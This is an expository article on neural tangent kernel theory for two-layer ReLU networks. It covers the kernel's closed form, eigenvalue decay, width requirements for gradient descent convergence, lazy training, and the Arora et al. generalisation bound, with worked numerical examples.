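# Neural tangent kernel bounds for two-layer networks: target correlation, eigenvalue decay and sample size

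## Two-layer networks, gradient features and the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input changes a neural network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. In that limit, the network is a linear model with a fixed set of features. Linear models are well understood, so researchers can use the kernel to calculate how many training examples a network needs to predict accurately on new inputs.

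The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer. Most authors call it a two-layer network, because they count layers of weights.

### The random-label puzzle

In classical learning theory, the number of examples a model needs grows with the size of the model. A network with many more weights than examples can memorise its training data, and the theory then gives no guarantee that it will predict well on new data.

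Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with labels drawn at random. One network had a single hidden layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 weights, about 24 per training image. With the true labels and no regularisation, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 50.51% on new ones. With random labels, it still reached 99.34% on the training images but only 10.61% on new ones, about what guessing would give. A convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights fitted both sets of labels perfectly, and its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

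The architecture, images and optimiser were the same in both runs. A bound on test error that depends only on the number of weights must hold for both, so it must allow an error as high as random guessing gives. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only changed the small network's test accuracy on true labels from 50.51% to 50.39%, so regularisation does not make the classical account work either. If gradient descent could reach only a simple subset of the functions a network can represent, random labels would have produced a high training error, and they did not (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026).

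Many other explanations are consistent with the experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and that an informative bound must also depend on something else, such as the norm of the weights or the geometry of the data. Bounds based on the tangent kernel take both the weight norm and the data geometry into account.

### The network and its gradient features

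Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, and Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed the same network:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x is a vector of d numbers, scaled to length 1. Each of the m hidden units has a weight vector w_r, whose entries start as independent Gaussian draws. The function σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, where σ(z) = z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is active on x when w_r·x ≥ 0. Each output weight a_r is set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip and then stays fixed, so gradient descent changes only the first layer. This simplifies the algebra, but the training loss is still neither convex nor smooth in the first-layer weights.

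Now move each weight vector from its starting value w_r(0) by a small amount δ_r. If unit r is active on x and stays active, its contribution to the output changes by exactly (1/√m) a_r δ_r·x. If it is inactive and stays inactive, nothing changes. Adding up the units gives the first-order expansion of the network around its starting weights:

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ_r δ_r·φ_r(x), where φ_r(x) = (a_r/√m) x if unit r is active on x at the start, and 0 otherwise.

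Here f_0 is the network before training. For a ReLU network, the error in this expansion comes entirely from units that switch between active and inactive as the weights move. Du and colleagues proved that most units in a sufficiently wide network do not switch during training, though the width their theorem requires grows as the sixth power of n.

Stacking the vectors φ_r(x) gives a list φ(x) of md numbers. These are the gradient features of x, the derivatives of the output with respect to the first-layer weights. They are non-linear in x, because x determines which blocks are zero, but the expanded model is linear in the weights. For ReLU, as Sutherland (2024) points out in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, σ(z) equals its own derivative times z, so f_0(x) is the inner product of φ(x) with the starting weights. The expanded network is then φ(x)·W, where W is the full list of current weights.

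The tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradient features of two inputs. The squares of the output weights all equal 1, so their signs drop out:

K_m(x,x') = φ(x)·φ(x') = (x·x') × (the fraction of units active on both x and x').

The factor 1/√m in the network appears twice in the product of gradients, so the kernel is an average over the m units. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, uses the law of large numbers to show that this average converges to a limit as the width m grows. Without the factor, the kernel would grow in proportion to m.

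The kernel describes how training on one input affects the output at another. A gradient step of size η on the squared error for a single example with input x and label y changes the weights by η(y − f(x))φ(x). To first order, this changes the output at another input x' by η(y − f(x))K_m(x,x'). This first-order change is zero if no unit is active on both inputs or if the inputs are orthogonal.

### The kernel in closed form

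In the infinite-width limit, the fraction of units active on both inputs becomes the probability that a random Gaussian vector w satisfies both w·x ≥ 0 and w·x' ≥ 0. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) gives a short proof by rotation.

Let θ be the angle between x and x'. Only the part of w that lies in the plane through x and x' affects the two inner products. A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the direction of that part is uniform on a circle. The unit is active on x if this direction is within 90° of x, and active on x' if it is within 90° of x'. Each condition covers a half-circle. The two half-circles are offset by θ, so they overlap in an arc of length π − θ. The full circle has length 2π, so the probability that the unit is active on both x and x' is (π − θ)/(2π).

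For inputs of unit length, x·x' = cos θ, so θ = arccos(x·x') and

K(x,x') = x·x' (π − arccos(x·x'))/(2π).

An input paired with itself gives K = 1/2, since a random unit is active on any given input with probability 1/2. At 60°, one unit in three is active on both inputs, so K = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The size of the starting weights does not affect these values, because only the direction of w determines whether a unit is active.

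At finite width the kernel fluctuates around this value. In a network of 1,000 units, the fraction of units active on both of two inputs 60° apart has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so K_m is 0.167 ± 0.007. Du and colleagues showed that the gap between the finite-width and infinite-width kernels shrinks as 1/√m.

### What training the output weights adds

If gradient descent also adjusts the output weights, each unit supplies one more feature, σ(w_r·x)/√m, the derivative of the output with respect to a_r. The kernel gains a second term, the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x') over random w. For standard Gaussian starting weights this average is (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π), and the total becomes

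(sin θ + 2(π − θ)cos θ)/(2π).

Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, treat both averages as members of one family, with an extra factor of 2 in front. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write down the two-layer kernel with both layers trained. Their kernel is exactly twice the expression above because they scale the network by √(2/m). Unlike the first-layer term, the output-weight term depends on the size of the starting weights, and halving those weights divides the term by four.

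As the angle θ between two inputs grows from zero, the first-layer kernel falls from 1/2 by roughly θ/(2π), while the output-weight term falls by roughly θ²/4. For inputs 10° apart, the drops are 0.035 and 0.007. So the network's ability to give different answers on nearby inputs comes mostly from the first layer. Bietti and Mairal found the same in the kernel's eigenvalues, where the contribution of the output weights becomes negligible for rapidly varying functions. Leaving the output weights fixed therefore loses little, and K will mean the first-layer kernel from here on.

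### Kernel matrix, eigenfunctions and norm

For n training inputs, the kernel matrix H is n-by-n with entries K(x_i,x_j). Its i-th row shows how much a gradient step on each training example changes the prediction on example i.

An eigenvector of H is a pattern of values across the training examples that H multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue λ_i. If the remaining errors form such a pattern, a small gradient step on all the examples shrinks every error by the same fraction, which is proportional to λ_i. Patterns with large eigenvalues have similar values on similar inputs. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so the eigenvalues always add up to n/2.

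Du and colleagues proved that all the eigenvalues are positive when no two training inputs are parallel. H is then invertible, so for any labels, including random ones, some choice of weights in the expanded model fits them. This explains the part of the puzzle about fitting, which is half of it.

Predictions on new inputs call for a version of H that does not depend on the particular sample. This is the kernel operator. It takes a function h and returns the function whose value at x is the average of K(x,x')h(x') over random inputs x'. An eigenfunction e_j is a function that the operator multiplies by a number μ_j, and it plays the part for the whole input distribution that an eigenvector plays for the sample. Multiplying by H sums over n examples where the operator averages, which is why λ_j is roughly n times μ_j. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding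 of Neural Networks*, set out the theorem that ties these objects together, due to Mercer:

K(x,x') = Σ_j μ_j e_j(x)e_j(x').

The eigenfunctions e_j are uncorrelated with each other and have mean square 1. If the target function g, which assigns the correct labels, lies entirely along these eigenfunctions, it can be written as g = Σ_j c_j e_j. The target coefficient c_j is the average of g(x)e_j(x) and measures how much of g lies along e_j.

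Mercer's formula also shows what a target costs in weights. It says that √μ_j e_j(x) can serve as the features of x. To produce c_j e_j from the feature √μ_j e_j, a linear model needs the weight c_j/√μ_j. The squared length of the smallest weight vector that represents g is then

‖g‖² = Σ_j c_j²/μ_j.

The square root of this sum is the kernel norm of g. A component of a given size adds more to the norm when its eigenfunction has a small eigenvalue, because the corresponding feature has small magnitude and needs a large weight. According to Telgarsky, the kernel norm corresponds to how far the network's weights have to move from their initial values.

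For a linear target g(x) = β·x, with β of length 1, moving every weight vector w_r by 2a_rβ/√m fits the target. Each active unit then adds (2/m)β·x to the output, and about half of the m units are active on any input, so the total is about β·x. The squared distance is m × 4/m = 4 for any m, although each unit moves by only 2/√m, which becomes tiny in a wide network. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, linear functions have eigenvalue 1/(4d) and this target has mean square 1/d. The formula gives their ratio, which is also 4, so no smaller movement of the weights fits the target.

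Less smooth targets have larger norms. In two dimensions, with inputs spread uniformly over the circle and φ now standing for the angle around it, the linear target cos φ has squared norm 4, while cos 2φ, which changes sign twice as often, has squared norm 8.9. The expanded model cannot represent cos 3φ at any norm. Every unit is active on exactly one of x and −x (apart from ties), so f(x) − f(−x) is always a linear function of x, but for cos 3φ this difference is 2 cos 3φ, which is not linear. Bietti and Mairal prove that, on the sphere, all components of odd degree 3 and above have eigenvalue zero. They note that adding a bias, a constant input to each unit, may remove these zero eigenvalues.

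### Rademacher complexity

Weight counting failed because it assigned the same complexity to every function a network can represent. Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, based on how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Each of the n training inputs x_i gets a random sign ε_i = ±1, and we find the function h in the class that maximizes (1/n) Σ_i ε_i h(x_i). The Rademacher complexity of the class on those inputs is the average of this maximum over all sign patterns. A low value limits the gap between training error and test error.

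Zhang and colleagues remark that the definition closely resembles their experiment. A class of networks that can fit random labels perfectly has complexity close to 1, the maximum for outputs between −1 and 1, so a bound based on that complexity is not useful.

The answer changes once the weights have a limited distance to travel. Consider the expanded model with weights at most B from their starting values. The best response to a given sign pattern is to move the full distance B in the direction of Σ_i ε_i φ(x_i), which gives (B/n) times the length of that vector. On average over the signs, the cross terms in its squared length cancel and leave Σ_i K(x_i,x_i) = n/2. The average length is at most the square root of this, so the complexity is at most

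(B/n) × √(n/2) = B/√(2n).

Neither the width nor the number of weights appears in this bound. The linear target above needs B = 2, and with 10,000 examples the set of functions within that distance has complexity at most 0.014. Arora and colleagues proved the same leading term for the actual network, with corrections that vanish as the width grows. They then computed B from the labels and the kernel matrix to get a bound on test error.

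So the network can have millions of weights, as long as they only have to move a short distance from their initial values to fit the labels. That distance depends on the labels, which we can illustrate with two training examples.

### Two training examples

For n = 2, the kernel matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and K = K(x_1,x_2) off the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are (1,1), with eigenvalue 1/2 + K, and (1,−1), with eigenvalue 1/2 − K. They correspond to equal and opposite labels, respectively. The angle between x_1 and x_2 affects only the eigenvalues.

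| Angle between inputs | Units active on both | K | Eigenvalue, equal labels | Eigenvalue, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 47.2% | 0.465 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| 60° | 33.3% | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 90° | 25.0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 120° | 16.7% | −0.083 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

At 60° the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, so errors that follow the equal-label pattern shrink twice as fast as those that follow the opposite-label pattern. At 10° they shrink about 28 times as fast. Nearly the same units are then active on both inputs, so a step on one example moves both predictions in the same direction, and with opposite labels the two steps almost cancel. Past 90° the inner product is negative, so a step that raises one output lowers the other, and opposite labels become the easier pattern. If the two inputs coincide, the eigenvalue for opposite labels is zero, since no function takes two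 values at one point.

The eigenvalues also determine how far the weights must move to fit given labels. If the network's output starts at zero, the smallest weight change that fits labels y on a sample has squared length Σ_i (v_i·y)²/λ_i, where the v_i are the unit eigenvectors. This is the kernel norm formula with the sample in place of the input distribution. For two examples with labels of ±1, the label vector has squared length 2 and lies along one eigenvector, so the weight change has squared length 2/λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. When the inputs are 60° apart, this is 3 for equal labels and 6 for opposite ones. When they are 10° apart, it is 2.1 for equal labels and 57 for opposite ones.

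Suppose now that coin flips decide the labels of the pair of inputs 10° apart. The labels agree half the time, and the squared length of the weight change needed to fit them averages about 30. If the target varies slowly enough to give both inputs the same label, the squared length is always 2.1. The network can fit both kinds of label, but to fit labels that disagree, its weights must move almost four times as far as they do on average for random labels at 60°, where the average squared length is only 4.5.

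## Why a very wide network trains like a linear model

The weight changes in the two-point example are those of the expanded model, and they apply to the actual network only if few units switch during training. Du and colleagues prove that few do when the network is wide enough. Without a large width, their argument would be circular, because the weights stay near their starting values if the training error falls quickly, but the error is only sure to fall quickly if the weights stay near those values.

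### Movement, switching and the kernel matrix

Write u for the list of the network's n predictions on the training inputs and y for the list of labels. The difference y − u is the residual, and gradient descent minimises half its squared length ‖y − u‖². With infinitesimally small steps, the predictions follow

du/dt = H(t)(y − u),

where H(t) is the n-by-n matrix of inner products of the current gradient features. At the start, H(t) differs from the infinite-width matrix H only by random fluctuation. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of H, and suppose for now that every eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ_min/2. Then ‖y − u‖² shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ_min t).

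The weights can move only a limited distance because the residual y − u decays exponentially. The gradient for a single weight vector w_r has a factor of 1/√m and sums n errors, so w_r moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖y − u‖. Integrating this bound over time gives a total distance of at most 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(λ_min√m). For labels of ordinary size, the initial residual has length about √n, so no weight vector moves further than roughly n/(λ_min√m).

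A unit can switch between active and inactive on an input x only if the initial value of w_r·x is closer to zero than the distance w_r moves. This initial value is drawn from a standard Gaussian, so if w_r moves a distance R, the probability that the unit can switch is at most 0.8R. In a network of 10,000 units, each weight vector has to move by 0.02 to fit the linear target of the previous section, so on average at most 1.6% of the units can switch on a given input.

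Each entry of H(t) is x_i·x_j times the fraction of units active on both inputs. It changes by no more than the fraction of units that have turned on or off for either input, which is about 1.6R on average. Summing over all n² entries bounds the change in the matrix, and therefore in each eigenvalue, by a quantity of order n²R. The eigenvalues stay above λ_min/2 if R is below a small constant times λ_min/n².

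So each weight vector moves by at most n/(λ_min√m), and the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix stay above λ_min/2 as long as no weight vector moves further than about λ_min/n². Leaving out constants, the first distance is smaller than the second when √m exceeds n³/λ_min², or m exceeds n⁶/λ_min⁴. At that width, we no longer need to assume that the eigenvalues stay above λ_min/2. For one to drop below that level, some weight vector would first have to move further than the second distance. But until an eigenvalue drops that low, every weight vector stays within the first distance, so this can't happen.

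Du and colleagues prove this for ordinary gradient descent, assuming that the inputs have length 1, no two inputs are parallel, and the labels are bounded. If the width is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ_min⁴δ³) and the step size η is of order λ_min/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, each step multiplies the squared training error by at most 1 − ηλ_min/2. The training error therefore goes to zero for any bounded labels, including random ones. Training the output weights as well leaves the rate unchanged and adds a logarithmic factor to the required width. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026) has the same lower bound of λ_min/2 for ReLU networks with biases.

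The required width, n⁶/λ_min⁴ up to constant factors, is enormous. The eigenvalues of H add up to n/2, so λ_min is at most 1/2 and the formula gives at least 16n⁶ units, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ for 1,000 examples. The required width is larger when inputs are similar. The formula gives about 5,200 units for the pair of inputs 60° apart and about 43 million for the pair 10° apart.

The mechanism appears at widths a computer can handle. Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with labels drawn from a Gaussian. In the wider networks, the error fell faster, fewer units switched, and the largest movement of any weight vector was smaller.

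### Error along each eigenvector

Once the kernel matrix is as good as fixed, the training error has an exact formula. A gradient step changes the predictions by ηH(y − u), so it multiplies the residual by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix. If the network's output starts at zero, the residual after k steps is (I − ηH)^k y. Along the eigenvector v_i, multiplying by (I − ηH) is the same as multiplying by the number 1 − ηλ_i, which gives

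‖y − u(k)‖² = Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)².

Arora and colleagues proved that the length of the actual network's residual stays within ε of this prediction at every step, under stricter conditions than those of Du and colleagues. The starting weights must have a standard deviation κ at most of order ε/√n, so that the untrained network's output is close to zero. Shrinking the weights does not change the gradient features, but it brings every w_r·x closer to zero, where a smaller movement can switch the unit. The width therefore has to grow as 1/κ². For a fixed failure probability, the required width is of order n⁷/(λ_min⁴κ²ε²), which is n⁸/(λ_min⁴ε⁴) even at the largest permitted κ.

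In the two-point example, equal labels and opposite labels each lie along a single eigenvector. With a step size of 0.1, these are the numbers of steps that bring the residual below 1% of its initial length:

| Angle between inputs | Steps, equal labels | Steps, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 46 | 1,316 |
| 60° | 67 | 136 |
| 90° | 90 | 90 |
| 120° | 109 | 77 |

Other labels combine an average, which gradient descent fits quickly, and a difference, which it fits slowly. Suppose the two inputs are 10° apart and their labels are 1 and 0. After 46 steps the predictions are 0.57 and 0.42. Their average is almost exactly right, but they differ by only 0.15 instead of 1. Fitting the difference takes more than a thousand further steps.

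The λ_min rate in Du and colleagues' theorem describes labels that lie entirely along the slowest eigenvector. Random ±1 labels are less extreme, with the same expected squared component along every eigenvector, including the slow ones. The labels of a slowly varying target lie mostly along the top eigenvectors, as Arora and colleagues also measured on image data, so gradient descent fits them sooner than random labels. This explains why Zhang and colleagues saw longer training with random labels.

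Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bound based on λ_min stayed nearly flat while the actual loss fell quickly. A curve that uses the whole spectrum, Σ_i λ_i(1 − ηλ_i)^(2k), matched the loss closely. This curve assumes that the squared residual along each eigenvector is proportional to the eigenvalue.

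They also prove that a smooth target avoids the worst case when two inputs are separated by a small angle θ. If the labels differ by at most a constant times θ, their squared component along the slow eigenvector is at most of order θ², while λ_min is of order θ, so the network has almost nothing to fit in the slow direction.

### Lower width requirements

Du and colleagues used only elementary probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) reduced it for inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, with n between d and a constant times d². Such inputs are rarely close to parallel, which keeps the kernel matrix well away from singular. For a smooth activation such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, gradient descent fits any labels once the number of first-layer weights, md, exceeds a constant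 times n². For ReLU, the guarantee requires md of order n⁴/d².

With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and with the unknown constants set to 1, these conditions require 100,000 smooth units or 10 million ReLU units, even for favourable inputs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi report that in practice networks fit their data once md exceeds n by a constant factor, which here would mean a small multiple of 10 units.

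Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, instead train a classifier with the logistic loss, which favors outputs of the right sign and does not require exact values. They assume a separation margin γ instead of a bound on λ_min. The margin is defined using a rule that assigns each unit a direction of movement, of length at most 1, based only on the unit's starting weights. For each example, the inner product of the input with a unit's direction is counted as zero if the unit is inactive on that input, and the results are averaged over random units. Ji and Telgarsky assume that for some rule this average has the sign of the label and a size of at least γ on every training example.

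The width then only has to be of order (ln(n/δ) + ln(1/ε)²)/γ⁸, where ε is the training loss to reach. This grows only logarithmically with n, but the constants are large. Even at the largest possible margin, 1/2, with ε and δ both equal to 0.01, the theorem's constants give a width of 2.2 billion units for 10,000 examples and 2.7 billion for 10 million.

The advantage disappears for random labels. Ji and Telgarsky show that the margin γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9 in this case, which makes 1/γ⁸ at least (20n)⁴. They also show that the width must grow with 1/γ to some extent. Their example is a classification problem in d dimensions (d ≥ 20) where the label depends on only two coordinates and the margin is at least 1/(60d). If the network has fewer than √(d − 2)/4 units, then with probability 1/2 no choice of weights in the expanded model classifies all of a certain four points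 correctly. Gradient descent on the actual network might still succeed, but a kernel argument could not prove that it does.

Their guarantee is also weaker in that reaching loss ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, rather than ln(1/ε) as in the squared-error theorems. The proof uses the identity from the previous section that a two-layer ReLU network's output equals its gradient features times its weights. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) points out that this identity does not carry over to deep networks.

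*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) makes the conditions more explicit, though hardly more practical. It proves a convergence theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. The theorem covers smooth bounded activations such as tanh, with both layers trained, and requires a width of order n⁴/λ_min⁴. The dependence on n drops from n⁶ to n⁴ because, with a smooth activation, every entry of the kernel matrix changes by at most order R. The whole matrix then changes by at most about nR, compared with n²R in the ReLU argument above.

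For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, Zhu's condition requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units. Only about 2 × 10⁸ of these are needed to bring the initial kernel matrix close to its infinite-width limit. The rest are needed to keep the matrix from drifting during training, so a sharper analysis of random initialisation would barely reduce the required width.

Marreddy and Liu quote a milder condition, a width of order 1/λ_min², in an informal statement that mentions only λ_min. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) reviews several convergence theorems for deep networks in the kernel regime and finds that all require a width at least polynomial in n. The paper avoids this requirement by analysing a different training method, in which a preconditioner rescales the gradient. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*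 (2026) analyses ordinary gradient descent and allows some layers to be narrow, but proves convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the training error may still be large.

### Output scale and lazy training

All these theorems assume a wide network, but the features stay fixed because of the scale of the output, not the width itself. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model whose output starts near zero behaves like its first-order expansion if that output is multiplied by a large enough number, which they called lazy training.

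A model with one weight shows why. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a label of 1. The only gradient feature is the derivative, 2αw. To fit the label, w has to reach √(1 + 1/α). When α = 1, that is 1.414, so the feature grows by 41% during training. When α = 100, it is 1.005, so the feature grows by 0.5%. With a larger output scale, a smaller change in the weight fits the label, so the feature changes by a smaller percentage.

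Chizat and colleagues derive a general criterion by comparing two relative changes over a single gradient step, that of the loss and that of the gradient features. For squared error, training is lazy when

‖f_0 − y‖ × ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here Df stands for the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and D²f for the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the features change. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α.

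For a two-layer network that multiplies the sum of its m units by a factor α(m), they show that the criterion is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mα(m)). Both terms shrink as m grows if α(m) = 1/√m, the choice made so far, but the second term stays at 1 if α(m) = 1/m.

To fit the linear target with the factor 1/√m, each weight vector moves by only 2/√m. With the factor 1/m, each unit contributes less to the output, so its weight vector would have to move by 2, whatever the width. The starting values w_r·x are typically about 1 in size, so a movement of 2 switches many units on or off and the first-order expansion no longer holds. The infinite-width limit is then called the mean-field limit. It is an equation for how the distribution of the weights changes over time, and the features change with it.

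Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors on a target produced by a network with three hidden units, using 100-dimensional inputs. As the width grew, the test error became high with 1/√m but stayed close to zero with 1/m. In another experiment, they fixed the width at 50 and increased only the size of the starting weights. Because both layers were trained, multiplying all starting weights by 10 multiplies the output by 100. As the starting weights grew, the test error rose until it levelled off at the error of the expanded model, so a network of 50 units can be fully lazy.

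How far the kernel drifts also depends on the step size. In *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), the kernel of a network of width 1,024 drifted during training by 83% of its initial smallest eigenvalue, and halving the step size reduced this to 26%.

"Lazy" describes single units fairly well, but the hidden layer as a whole less well. In the linear example, the squared movements of the m weight vectors always add up to 4. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured the same effect in the outputs of hidden units. As the network widens, the change in each output vanishes, but the length of the vector of all these changes does not.

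### Noise and weight decay

The proofs so far assume that each weight vector stays close to where it started. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and random noise in the gradient steps moves every unit. Neither effect shrinks as the network gets wider, so the assumption fails. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* that training can still resemble a kernel method under these conditions.

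Chen and colleagues use the fact that the kernel is an average over units, so it depends only on the overall distribution of the units' weights. Individual units can therefore move far from their starting points without changing the kernel much, as long as that distribution stays about the same. They choose the noise so that it exactly balances the weight decay when the weights follow their starting Gaussian distribution. Together, the noise and weight decay then penalize moving the distribution away from that Gaussian.

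Write the output as α times the average over units, so that α = √m corresponds to the factor 1/√m and α = 1 to the factor 1/m. If α is large enough, the training loss at time t is at most

2 exp(−2α²λ_min t/n) + Cρ²n²/(α²λ_min²),

where ρ is the strength of the weight decay and C depends on the input dimension and the activation. The first term is the exponential decrease familiar from the noiseless case. The second does not shrink with time, so the guarantee stops at a small positive loss, but doubling α divides it by four. The bound on how far the distribution of weights moves also falls as 1/α².

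The result holds in the infinite-width limit and for smooth bounded activations, so it does not cover ReLU. *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets* (2025) gives a guarantee for noisy training at any finite width.

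## The generalisation bound computed from labels and kernel matrix

Arora and colleagues turned the distance that the weights must travel to fit the training labels into a bound on test error, whose main term is

√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n).

Here yᵀH⁻¹y equals Σ_i (v_i·y)²/λ_i, the squared weight change from the two-point example. It depends only on the training data and not on the network's width, so one can compute it before training any network.

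### How far the weights move

One gradient step changes the weights by η Σ_i (y_i − u_i)φ(x_i), where u_i is the current prediction on x_i. Suppose that the gradient features stay fixed and the output starts at zero. The residual after k steps is then (I − ηH)^k y, and adding up all the steps gives a total weight change of

Σ_i b_i φ(x_i), where b = η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …]y.

The bracket is a geometric series. For a number r between −1 and 1, the series 1 + r + r² + … adds up to 1/(1 − r). The same rule holds along each eigenvector of H when the step size is small, so the bracket equals (ηH)⁻¹ and b = H⁻¹y. The inner products of the features are the entries of H, so the squared length of the weight change is

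bᵀHb = yᵀH⁻¹HH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

Gradient descent therefore finds the smallest weight change that fits the labels, without any penalty on the weights.

The actual network moves slightly differently because its output does not start at exactly zero, its kernel matrix differs from H, and some units switch during training. Arora and colleagues proved that these effects add at most two terms. The first is of order nκ/(λ_min δ), where κ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and δ is the failure probability. The second shrinks as m^(−1/4). Small starting weights keep the first term small, and a large width then keeps the second small.

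### From distance to test error

For very wide networks with weights at most B from their starting values, the Rademacher complexity is at most about B/√(2n). A standard theorem turns this into a bound on test loss. Take a loss between 0 and 1 that never changes by more than the prediction does. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the test loss of every function in the class exceeds its training loss by at most twice the complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Training brings the training loss close to zero, and setting B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) gives

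2 × √(yᵀH⁻¹y)/√(2n) = √(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n).

There is a catch, because the theorem needs a class chosen before anyone sees the data, while this B depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to B = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a limit of order √(n/λ_min), and then use the smallest class that contains the trained network. Making all these statements hold at once costs a logarithm. The full bound on the test loss is

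√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + O(√(ln(n/(λ_0 δ))/n)).

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ under these conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, with inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1.
- With probability at least 1 − δ/3, the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ_0, a fixed positive number.
- The starting weights have a standard deviation κ of order λ_0δ/n or less, and the width is at least 1/κ² times an unspecified polynomial in n, 1/λ_0 and 1/δ.
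- The step size η is at most of order λ_0/n², and training runs for at least order ln(n/δ)/(ηλ_0) steps, which is long enough to fit the labels almost exactly.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1, is zero when the prediction equals the label, and changes by at most as much as the prediction.

Absolute error capped at 1 is one such loss. For labels of ±1, the same bound also applies to the fraction of new inputs the network misclassifies.

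The second error term is not always small. Even without the extra logarithm, 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with δ = 0.01 is 0.115 for 1,800 examples and 0.049 for 10,000.

In the two-point example, n = 2, so the main term equals the distance the weights move. When the inputs are 60° apart, it is 1.7 for equal labels and 2.4 for opposite ones. At 10°, the corresponding values are 1.4 and 7.6. The loss cannot exceed 1, so none of these values limits the test error.

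The bound becomes informative only if yᵀH⁻¹y grows more slowly than n. This holds for any target g with a finite kernel norm. The weight vector that represents g everywhere also fits any sample labelled by g, so yᵀH⁻¹y is at most ‖g‖² for every sample size. For a linear target with β of length 1, ‖g‖² is 4, so the main term is at most √(8/n).

### Sample sizes for polynomial targets

Arora and colleagues worked out such limits for a family of targets. If y_i = α(β·x_i)^p for every training example, where p is 1 or an even number, then

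√(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖^p.

The proof expands the kernel as a power series in t = x·x':

K = t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + 3t⁶/(80π) + …

All the coefficients are positive, and no odd power above the first appears, so the theorem leaves those powers out. Each power (x·x')^p is an inner product of features, which are all the products of p input coordinates. The function (β·x)^p is linear in these features, with a weight vector of length ‖β‖^p.

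In the full kernel, the features for power p carry a factor √a_p, where a_p is the coefficient of t^p in the series. Dividing the weights by √a_p compensates for this factor, so the squared distance for α(β·x)^p is at most α²‖β‖^(2p)/a_p. The other powers only add features, which cannot increase the minimum length of the weight vector.

To bring the main term down to 0.1, n must be 200 times yᵀH⁻¹y. With |α| and ‖β‖ equal to 1, the theorem's constant gives 1,800 examples for p = 1 and 28,800 for p = 4. Using the series coefficients instead gives 800 and about 7,500.

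A sum of such terms needs a distance of at most the sum of their separate limits, because distances at worst add up. For a quadratic target xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix, the distance is at most six times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A. Arora and colleagues write the squared distance as proportional to this sum, but it should be proportional to the square of the sum, since doubling every label multiplies yᵀH⁻¹y by four.

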